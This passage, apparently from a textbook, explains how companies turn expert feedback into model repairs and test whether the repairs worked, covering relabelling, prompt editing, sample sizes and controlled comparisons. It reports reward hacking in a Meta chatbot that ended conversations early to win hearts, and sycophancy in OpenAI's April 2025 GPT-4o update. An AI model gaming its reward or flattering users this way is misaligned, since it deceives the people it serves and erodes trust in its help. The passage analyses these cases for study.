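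If the expert relies on information that the model never receives, such as the column headings of new datasets, the developer can add it as a feature. This takes longer than a repair because she has to compute the feature for every dataset, and the model needs enough varied examples to learn what the headings mean for different analysts.

Relabelling is suitable when the training data contain wrong labels. If a backup program opened the archive's files every night and the company counted this as use, the developer should relabel every opening by that program. Correcting only the 12 datasets the reviewer complained about would leave the other false labels in place.

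When labels need human judgement, the company has to decide how many people should judge each item. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CharacterFlywheel*, while developing Meta's chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three annotators chose the more engaging of two replies. The researchers then trained models to predict the preferred reply, using either only the pairs on which all three agreed or every pair with one randomly chosen opinion. On test pairs with unanimous answers, both versions of one model were right about 71 per cent of the time, up from 67 per cent before training. On test pairs with a single random opinion, accuracy stayed between 59 and 60 per cent, so the improvement barely showed. One opinion per item may therefore be enough for training on a large collection of subjective judgements, while the test set needs several. Nie and colleagues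 caution that factual tasks may require stricter agreement.

Reweighting is useful when the labels are right but the cases are rare. If new datasets supply 200 of 10,000 training examples, multiplying their weight by ten raises their share of the total weight from 2 to 17 per cent. The model still has only 200 different examples, and it may memorise their peculiarities. Any wrong labels among them will also count ten times as much.

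A rule outside the model is best for a condition with no exceptions. For example, the system should never recommend a dataset that the analyst has no permission to open, and the software can check this directly, so the model doesn't need to learn it from examples. A rule that hid the whole archive would be a bad one because, among the 25 archive datasets in the sample, it would remove 11 suitable recommendations along with 14 poor ones.

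Maya's wish for a wider range of databases is harder to act on. She considers adding synthetic examples to connect parts of the graph that have no path between them. These might broaden the recommendations, but they would teach the model unconfirmed relationships. Limiting how many items in the final list can come from one part of the graph would add variety without putting invented facts into the training data.

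Changing the wrong part of the training process may not fix a fault. Nie and colleagues suspected that a chatbot used too many emojis partly because it copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Developers often blame this fault on the reward model, which scores replies during training. To test this, the researchers removed all emojis from the text that the reward model received, so it could no longer reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers therefore also clean the earlier messages in the training conversations.

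### Export and re-import in RekomGNN

RekomGNN saves the reviewer's star ratings, lets the reviewer revise them at any time, and exports them as a CSV file, a plain table that many programs can open. It has no button for changing the model, so the engineers analyse the file, change the model with their usual tools, and load the new model's results into RekomGNN for another review. Brumar and colleagues do not describe training the model on the ratings.

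The engineers preferred this arrangement because it fitted their "existing, and ever changing, workflows". They already had software for adjusting neural networks and would have had to keep a second version inside RekomGNN up to date. Maya also uses her flags after the change to check whether the same recommendations have improved.

Ratings kept in a separate file can easily lose their context. A company that copies this design should record the starting node, the model version and the date with each rating. Without the starting node, a developer could conclude that a workbook is bad when it was only wrong for that analyst.

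### Why a few dozen ratings rarely suffice for training

In the invented company, 12 notes about old figures were enough to find a fault that affected hundreds of recommendations, because a person could open the files, read the catalogue and follow a date through the software. A model trained on the same 12 ratings would have none of that evidence. It could just as easily learn to avoid old files, archive files, long titles or anything else the 12 recommendations had in common.

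Maya's ratings would also be few compared with the 459,150 edges in the graph RekomGNN learns from. If she added 40 ratings as training examples and wanted them to have a tenth of the total weight, each would have to count as much as about 1,300 edges, so one careless rating could do the model a lot of damage.

Companies that do train on ratings use far more of them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta trained a model to predict when a user would give a chatbot's message a heart (a "Love reaction"). They used a million examples, 100,000 of them with a heart. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so collecting 100,000 would take roughly 100 million messages. A smaller model would need less data, but a panel of experts could not provide nearly as many ratings as Meta used.

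### Two designs that avoid retraining

Small amounts of feedback can still change a system directly if people can edit part of it. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) uses PatchCore, which looks for defects in photographs of factory products. PatchCore divides a photograph into 784 patches and compares each with a memory bank of patches from good products. For each patch, it calculates the average distance to the nine most similar patches in the bank. The largest of these averages is the photograph's score, and a high score suggests a defect.

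When PatchCore raises a false alarm, a quality engineer marks the photograph as normal. The software then adds the photograph's patches to the bank, except those that closely resemble patches already there. Similar products get lower anomaly scores immediately, with no retraining. If the engineer reports a missed defect, the software deletes a few stored patches that resemble part of the defect.

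The researchers tested this on 15 kinds of product and material. When they built each bank from only ten good examples, corrections significantly improved detection for 12 of the 15 and closed a median of 66 per cent of the gap to a bank built from the full training set. With full banks, detection improved significantly for only four. The best result was for toothbrushes, where about 13 reviews raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.97 without the filter for similar patches. The filter reduced the gain but cut the number of kinds that corrections significantly harmed from four to one.

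These results assume an ideal reviewer. Abbas and colleagues simulated the engineer using the correct answers and presented only photographs that PatchCore had got wrong. A real engineer would also have to look at correctly flagged defects to find the false alarms, so the work would take more than 13 reviews. Real engineers also make mistakes, and one defect marked as normal could add as many as 784 bad patches to a bank that starts with 78. Corrections for missed defects achieved almost nothing, even with perfect answers.

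Scores on the photographs that the engineer had corrected were also a misleading measure of progress. Patches from those photographs were now in the bank, so the scores improved even in categories where detection on new photographs got worse. The method works only for detectors that store examples. The invented company's graph neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters, so a developer has no entry to delete.

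In a system that runs on a language model, feedback can be used to edit the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives. CALICO (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a tool for researchers who use a language model to label text according to a codebook, a guide that defines each label. An expert reads some of the model's labels and comments on them in ordinary language. She might say, for example, that the model treats every mention of a feeling as an intimate disclosure. CALICO turns her comments into general guidance and proposes a new prompt with the changes marked. It saves the prompt only if she approves, so she can catch a misreading of her comments before it affects thousands of labels.

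This is a sensible design, but the paper doesn't measure how well the comments work. Its results come from a different part of CALICO, which uses examples that experts have already labelled to improve prompts. Across four questions about people's conversations with AI companions, that method raised average agreement with one expert from 58.5 to 71.5 per cent, and with another from 56.1 to 63.5 per cent. For each question, it used roughly 20 to 50 labelled examples to find improvements and a larger set to decide which to keep. The language model could already read the messages, so it needed far less data than a model trained from scratch.

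The two experts often disagreed, and the improved prompts reproduced their disagreement. On the question about intimacy, they had given the same label only 35 per cent of the time:

| Prompt improved with labels from | Agreement with expert A | Agreement with expert B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expert A | 75% | 41% |
| Expert B | 51% | 71% |

The test had only 35 messages, but the gaps are large. A company that adjusts a prompt to one expert's comments adopts that expert's standard, so it should make sure it wants that standard.

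### What happens when ratings become the goal

With enough ratings, a company can train on them directly, but a model may then learn to earn good ratings without becoming more useful. Han and colleagues compared three versions of a chatbot, changing only the weight that training gave to predicted hearts and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety the same.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
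|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one in the training data. The chatbot trained with the highest weight on hearts began saying goodbye to people who had not finished talking. Engineers call this *reward hacking*. The paper's introduction describes the chatbots as "maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16 per cent fall in the helpfulness score.

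Nie and colleagues later concluded that models trained on thumbs-up and similar signals were unsuitable as a direct training goal. In their data, users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and seldom gave one to a useful clarifying question. The team now uses these signals only to help rank candidate replies when selecting training examples.

Training on carefully collected judgements can also go wrong. The main reward model in that project learned from trained annotators' comparisons. It scored the twelfth version of the chatbot above its predecessor in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on users' conversations. That figure was unusually high, yet one of the two measures of user engagement fell by 2.9 per cent and the other hardly changed. The team now treats a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning. Expert ratings are probably a better guide than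 hearts, but training can exploit their weaknesses too.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a quick remedy and began restoring the previous version the next day.

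OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

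| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The preference reverses once users' ratings have more than a third of the weight. Giving those ratings enough weight therefore has the same result as removing the signal that favours honesty.

OpenAI did not publish how it weighted its reward signals or any separate results for the new reward, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The case alone is therefore weak evidence that the thumbs ratings caused the problem. Meta's comparison is stronger evidence about the effect of ratings because Meta varied only the weight on hearts. A company that wants to train on ratings should start with a small weight, try several, and read the resulting answers for behaviour that the ratings might reward by accident.

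Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. The standard tests looked good, and users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares them with the rest. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

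The good A/B result was less independent of the training than it looked, because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the company had just trained the model to earn better ratings. Ratings could rise because the model was better or because it was more flattering. The testers were judging something else, so their unease deserved more weight than such a vague concern usually would.

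One tester's hunch may not justify stopping a release. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, so nobody outside the company can tell how reliable such feelings are. A reasonable response is to delay the release long enough to find out what caused the unease. The testers could mark the answers that bothered them and compare them with the old model's answers, without knowing which model wrote which. This is similar to showing pairs of cases to a lawyer who has only a general sense of what is wrong. If a pattern emerges, the developers can write a test for it. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release on qualitative evidence even if its A/B tests look good, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy.

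### A record for each piece of feedback

Reviewers' feedback is easily lost before developers act on it. Nie and colleagues describe three failures of their chatbot, the remedy for each and its effect. For example, the chatbot often answered Hindi speakers in English. The team added training examples based on real failures, along with comparisons that corrected the reward model's preference for English, and the failure rate on a difficult test fell from 75 to 1.5 per cent. A company should also record who is responsible for each change and what it told the reviewer.

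Two entries in the invented company's record might read:

| Field | Out-of-date archive figures | Old figures in sales recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 12 shown datasets, with links to the ratings and the model version | 4 datasets on which two experts disagreed |
| Suspected cause | The import replaces unreadable dates with today's date | Analysts may want different things |
| Change made | Corrected the date conversion and retrained the model | None until the company has asked the analysts |
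| Owner | The developer responsible for imports | The lead reviewer |
| Result | Awaiting a test on new recommendations | Awaiting the analysts' answers |
| Reply to the reviewer | "The system gave these files the wrong date. We have corrected it, and old files should now rank lower. Is that what you wanted?" | "We have kept both of your verdicts and will ask the analysts which they prefer." |

The record should include decisions not to change the model, or another developer may investigate the same complaint six months later. The result should stay blank until someone has tested the change, because readers can easily assume that a completed change fixed the problem.

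The reply lets the reviewer correct the developer. If she had meant that the archive's figures were incomplete as well as old, she would see from "old files should now rank lower" that the developer had understood only half the problem.

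## Testing whether the review improved the model

The invented company has corrected its date conversion and retrained the model, but the result in its record is still blank. Before filling it in, the company should separate four questions: whether reviewers like the tool, whether they find real faults, whether the model improves, and whether the improvement is worth the experts' time. Evidence that answers one question may not help answer another. For example, reviewers may like a tool that leads them to report faults that don't exist, and repairing a real fault may barely improve the model if the fault affects hardly any recommendations.

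### Approval and real faults

Brumar and colleagues offer the two scenarios with Maya and the comments of their nine collaborators as evidence for RekomGNN. Neither scenario goes as far as retraining the model. The collaborators were positive, and one engineer thought exploring connections between distant items could be "super valuable". The researchers found no concrete way to make the tool easier to learn.

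These findings are evidence that engineers liked the tool and could imagine using it, but they do not establish that the faults were real or that anyone's recommendations improved. The paper's abstract rightly claims only that the tool helps experts make assessments they can use to refine the model.

Reviewers' approval of a tool is a poor guide to whether the faults it suggests are real. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, students found PlaneSpot's groups of photographs much easier to describe than random errors and about as easy as Domino's, but only Domino's groups led to significantly more accurate descriptions. A company that chose a tool by asking reviewers which one made the faults clearer could easily pick one that misleads them.

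### What two surveys found

RekomGNN's evaluation is typical of its field. Subramonyam and Hullman recorded what each of their 52 papers on visual tools offered as evidence:

| Evidence in the paper | Papers out of 52 |
|---|---:|
| Users' opinions of the tool | 34 |
| An action that somebody took or might take | 42 |
| At least one action that somebody took | 27 |
| At least one action that an expert took | 15 |
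| A description or measurement of an action's effect on the model or its pipeline | 19 |

Only five papers included both machine-learning experts and domain experts as participants in the research on what the tool should do. Researchers have therefore rarely studied the handover from domain expert to developer, on which this kind of review depends.

Even the 19 papers that describe an effect do not establish a typical gain. Subramonyam and Hullman compare a successful example to an existence proof, because it shows that a tool can help once but not that it helps on average. To show an average benefit, researchers would have to study more cases and compare them with what experts do without the tool. They would also have to explain how they chose their examples, and only one paper described a wide search for good ones. Subramonyam and Hullman ask researchers to publish the model's performance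 before and after a change and the time and effort they spent finding their examples.

A newer survey, *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable. It classifies 184 papers from ten years of the IEEE VIS conference. In 60.3 per cent of them, someone took a concrete action with the tool's support, such as editing data or adjusting the model's settings. Another 12.5 per cent report an action outside the tool, 12 per cent describe one only as a possibility, and 15.2 per cent report none. Xing and colleagues conclude that their work provides "unequivocal evidence showing the merits" of visual analytics in machine learning.

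Their data do not support so strong a conclusion. They classified each paper in 24 ways, including the type of action and whether the tool supported it, but none of these records whether the model improved. A change that made the model worse would also count as a concrete action. The papers also come from a conference where researchers present new tools, and people seldom write a paper about a tool that failed. The survey is good evidence that people can act on what they see in these tools. Xing and colleagues list a related problem as unsolved, which is how to tell whether a tool that only explains a model leads to better results when the changes are made outside the tool, perhaps days later. RekomGNN's engineers also change their model outside the tool, so its evaluators would face the same difficulty.

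The survey also found that, among 118 papers on steering a model's development, 95 workflows displayed data from the model's evaluation and only 33 displayed data from its preparation. Xing and colleagues suggest that the tools support diagnosing symptoms too much and treating causes too little. In the invented archive example, a chart of scores could lead a reviewer to the archive but not to the blank dates, which existed only between two steps of pre-processing.

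### Why rating the flagged items again misleads

Maya plans to check later whether the recommendations she flagged have changed. This is a sensible way to confirm that a repair affected them, but it is a bad measure of whether the model improved.

Suppose that 20 of 100 recommendations are truly poor. A reviewer catches 80 per cent of the poor ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest, so she flags 24 in total. A month later she rates all 100 again. The model has not changed, and her new mistakes are independent of the old ones.

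| | Truly poor | Suitable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged the first time | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Of these, flagged again | 12.8 | 0.8 | 13.6 |
| Not flagged the first time | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Of these, flagged the second time | 3.2 | 7.2 | 10.4 |

If she looked only at the 24 flagged items, she would flag about 14 of them again and might report that errors had fallen by 43 per cent. Over all 100 items, she would flag 24 both times. Errors appear to fall because the flagged group contains most of her false alarms, which she is unlikely to repeat. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Real reviewers repeat some of their mistakes, so the false improvement would usually be smaller.

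The effect can be large in real data. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) reanalyses a benchmark that compares AI agents with and without written guides called skills. In the cases selected because the guides seemed to do harm, success rates were on average 56.2 percentage points lower with the guides. In trials of the same cases that were not used for the selection, they were only 9.9 points lower. Some of the harm was real, but more than four-fifths of the original drop came from selecting bad results.

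A language model's answers can also vary between runs. *Phantom Gains* (2026) reports that when an unchanged model was given the same 200 mathematics problems twice, its result changed from right to wrong or the reverse on 7.5 per cent of them. Retesting only the problems it had failed would have made the model appear to improve.

*Al-Khwarizmi* (2025) reports a test of human feedback in which a language model wrote programs to describe physical systems and people commented on the results over five rounds. The researchers chose the five worst-scoring programs that met their criteria, and a program with an unusually bad score will often do better on the next attempt even without feedback. Even so, feedback brought no improvement in many cases. We would need to know what five more attempts without feedback would have achieved before crediting it with the gains that did occur.

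Using flagged items has two other problems. The developer may have studied them while making the repair, so the model may improve more on them than on the rest. This happened in the factory-inspection study with the photographs that a simulated engineer corrected. Testing on flagged items also cannot reveal new faults in recommendations that used to be good.

Testing on a small set of unused cases removes most of the error in the measured improvement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines systems that repeatedly revise their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 new items took a tenth as many evaluations as the search for the best version. It removed the bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 percentage points.

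### A fair comparison of two versions

The invented company should have the old and new versions make recommendations for the same analysts on the same day. It should then draw a random sample from each version's recommendations, leaving out anything that reviewers or developers used to find or repair the fault. The software should mix the two samples and hide the version, the score and the source system.

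The reviewers should not have proposed the repair and preferably should not know what it was. The lead reviewer would recognise a sales table from 2014 as the old version's recommendation, even without a label, and might then rate the new version's recommendations higher. Two other sales experts could do the rating, provided the company has checked how well they agree.

As with the diagnosis, the company should write down in advance what it will count as success. The measure should also differ from what the developers trained the model to maximise. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update did not meet this second condition.

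The test itself also needs to be checked. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026), which describes a check that new versions of an AI agent must pass before release, recommends asking whether the check raises false alarms when nothing has changed and how large a decline must be for the check to detect it. At the agent's level of use, the check could detect only large declines. The invented company could give two samples from the old version different secret labels and compare their ratings. If it repeatedly found a statistically significant difference, something would be wrong with the sampling or the rating.

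### How many recommendations to rate

Of the 100 recommendations originally shown, 20 were poor, 12 of them because of old archive figures. If the repair replaces all 12 with suitable datasets, the share of poor recommendations will fall from 20 to 8 per cent. If it replaces only half, the share will fall to 14 per cent.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the company needs roughly this many ratings of each version:

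n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of poor recommendations in the old and new versions, and 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. The last column of the table is calculated assuming that reviewers miss a fifth of the poor recommendations and wrongly flag a tenth of the suitable ones, as in the earlier example.

| Poor recommendations, old to new | Ratings per version, perfect reviewers | Ratings per version, imperfect reviewers |
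|---|---:|---:|
| 20% to 8% | 130 | 350 |
| 20% to 10% | 200 | 520 |
| 20% to 14% | 610 | 1,520 |
| 20% to 17% | 2,630 | 6,290 |

Halving the improvement from 12 to 6 points multiplies the number of ratings needed to detect it by almost five. Reviewers' mistakes also increase the number needed, because they shrink the measured difference. For example, a true fall from 20 to 8 per cent could appear as a fall from 24 to 15.6 per cent. By reducing such mistakes, clearer criteria may save more work than they take to write.

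A non-significant result does not prove that the repair failed. With 130 error-free ratings per version, the company would miss a fall to 14 per cent about three times in four. It should report the estimated difference with its margin of error.

The company needs far fewer ratings if the two versions mostly recommend the same things. Suppose the new version keeps 1,700 of the old version's 2,000 recommendations and replaces 300. The 1,700 shared items cannot contribute to any difference in quality, so the reviewers need to rate only random samples of the dropped and new items. If 48 of 60 dropped items and 12 of 60 new ones are poor, the share of poor items among those changed has fallen by 60 percentage points. The changed items are 15 per cent of the list, so the overall improvement is 9 points, with a margin of about 2 points either way. Rating 130 items from each full list would take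 more than twice as many ratings and leave a margin of about 8 points. This method does not measure the effect of changes in the list's order, which the company would have to test separately.

### Checking for harm elsewhere

A model can reduce its share of poor recommendations by recommending less. Suppose the invented company's new version stops showing 400 of the 2,000 recommendations, of which 250 are poor and 150 suitable. Only 150 of the remaining 1,600 are poor, so the share falls from 20 to 9 per cent. But the number of suitable recommendations wrongly withheld rises from 800 to 950. Over all 10,000 possible recommendations, errors of both kinds fall only from 1,200 to 1,100, or from 12 to 11 per cent. The test therefore has to include withheld recommendations, weighted as in the original review.

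*Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that answers doctors' questions from a table of cancer trials. The system turned corrections on 299 questions into reusable rules. On 1,201 other questions, its F1, a score that falls for both missing and wrong values, rose from 77.9 to 84.9 per cent. To check that the system had not just memorised answers, the researchers repeated the test with corrections from only half of the trials. Accuracy on the other half still rose from 84.1 to 90.5 per cent. An average can also rise when performance on one group of questions falls sharply.

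The questions belonged to 31 families, such as dosing schedules and types of endpoint. Ten families improved by more than one point and 20 hardly changed. The remaining family had 17 questions about drugs that block blood-vessel growth, and its F1 fell from 100 to 5.9 per cent because the system applied a rule it had learned for a neighbouring family. This drop lowered the overall score by only about 1.3 points. A random sample of 130 questions would have contained about two from this family, with a one-in-seven chance of containing none.

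The company should therefore add cases from the slices that the repair could plausibly damage, such as the suitable archive datasets whose dates had been blank. *HiBug2* (2025) suggests a way to divide the remaining cases. It retrained an image model on 20 images from one faulty slice, then measured the model's accuracy on images that matched the slice, images from overlapping slices, and images from slices with no overlap. It concluded that different slices do not always represent separate faults, so a repair may help cases outside its target as well as harm them.

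### Expert feedback against a control

Even a fair comparison of two versions does not show that expert review caused the improvement. The developer might have found the blank dates on her own if she had spent the same time counting missing values. To find out what the experts contributed, the company needs a comparison team with the same model, data and total working hours, but no expert ratings or notes. New reviewers would then judge the original model and both teams' versions in one mixed sample. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) calls a baseline with equal resources a "budget-matched comparator" and recommends it for AI systems that improve themselves.

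Comparing one team of each kind would still give only weak evidence, because one developer may be luckier or more skilled than another. A large company could repeat the comparison on several models and assign the teams at random. For most companies this would be too expensive, so they have to rely on the little research that exists.

*CARF* (Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test. The researchers trained three versions of a language model to select articles for a review of research on causes of death. Three experts had already decided which articles were eligible. A larger model judged the training articles without seeing those decisions, and an expert wrote a note on its reasoning in each of the 1,346 cases where it disagreed with them. The researchers tested the three versions on 1,000 articles not used in training, of which 166 were eligible. They also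 tested general-purpose models with no special training.

| Version | Eligible articles found, out of 166 | Ineligible articles included |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained on the larger model's reasoning, without expert input | 160 | 325 |
| Trained on the experts' decisions only | 151 | 106 |
| Trained on decisions, reasoning and expert notes | 160 | 119 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, untrained for the task | 156 | 149 |
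| Claude Sonnet-5, untrained for the task | 153 | 117 |

Expert input clearly helped the smaller model. Adding the experts' decisions and notes to training on reasoning alone removed 206 wrong inclusions without losing any more eligible articles. The value of the notes themselves is less certain. The version trained with notes found nine more eligible articles than the one trained only on decisions, but it also made 13 more wrong inclusions, and their F1 scores were almost equal (0.719 and 0.714).

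Missing nine fewer articles could matter, because a reader can discard a wrongly included article later but will probably never see a missed one. Whether the gap is more than luck depends on how many of the same articles both versions missed. If the version with notes missed only articles that the other also missed, chance would produce such a gap about four times in a thousand. If the two versions missed entirely different articles, chance would produce it about eight times in a hundred. Agarwal and colleagues also trained each version only once, and another training run might have changed which version missed fewer articles.

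The comparison does not isolate the effect of the notes either, because the version trained on decisions had no reasoning to learn from and no version combined decisions and reasoning without notes. The version with notes also took more of the experts' time, which they could have used to classify more articles. In a smaller test, the model found 92 per cent of the eligible articles with 100 notes and 96 per cent with either 500 or all 1,346. If that result is reliable, more than 800 of the notes did not help the model find more eligible articles.

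*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 74 doctors, nurses and other healthcare workers, some still in training. Each had ten minutes to improve the training data of a model that predicts diabetes. Half could choose which measurements the model used and set limits on their values. The other half could only review and select automatic corrections. In the first group, 84 per cent improved on the original model's accuracy, compared with 67 per cent in the second. Participants could retrain the model as often as time allowed, so some of these improvements may have come from repeated attempts. The number of attempts did not differ significantly between the groups.

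This is good evidence that experts did better with direct control in this task. It does not show what expertise added, because both groups were experts, and developers given the same ten minutes might have done as well. Changes in trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so a questionnaire about trust would not have detected the difference in results.

The cancer-trial study has a clear before-and-after comparison on unused questions, but Roy Choudhury and colleagues simulated the corrections from reference answers. Real experts would have made some mistakes and needed time to write their corrections.

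### Whether the gain repays the experts' time

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that an untrained general-purpose model may be the better choice in some projects because it needs no expert notes. If each note took two minutes, a figure assumed here for illustration, 1,346 notes would take an expert about 45 hours. Whether nine more articles are worth that time depends on the review, since one missed study could matter a great deal to a health authority but hardly at all to someone preparing a general overview.

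If each rating takes three minutes, the invented company's lead reviewer spent 10 hours on 200 ratings and the second expert spent 5 hours on 100. The 60 ratings used to check two patterns on new cases took 3 hours. A test with 130 ratings of each version would take another 13 hours, for a total of 31.

If the share of poor recommendations falls from 20 to 8 per cent, analysts receive 240 fewer poor ones in every 2,000. Suppose they would have opened half of these and lost 15 minutes on each. The repair then saves 30 hours in the first 2,000 recommendations, almost as many as the experts spent on the review, and another 30 in each later set of 2,000. This comparison excludes the developer's hours and the benefit of any bad forecast that the repair prevents.

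For a smaller improvement, the test may not be worth the time it takes. A fall to 14 per cent would save 15 hours per 2,000 recommendations, but reliably detecting it with two full samples would take 1,220 ratings, or 61 hours. The company could reasonably keep the date repair without that test, because the dates now match the catalogue and it can look for serious harm with a smaller check. It has more reason to run a full test before it builds an expensive new feature or makes expert review permanent.

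From the beginning, the company should separately record the hours spent on rating, discussion, diagnosis, repair and testing. If rating takes most of the time, it could draw smaller samples or ask fewer questions. If most of the time goes into explaining the notes to developers, a better review form would probably save more time.
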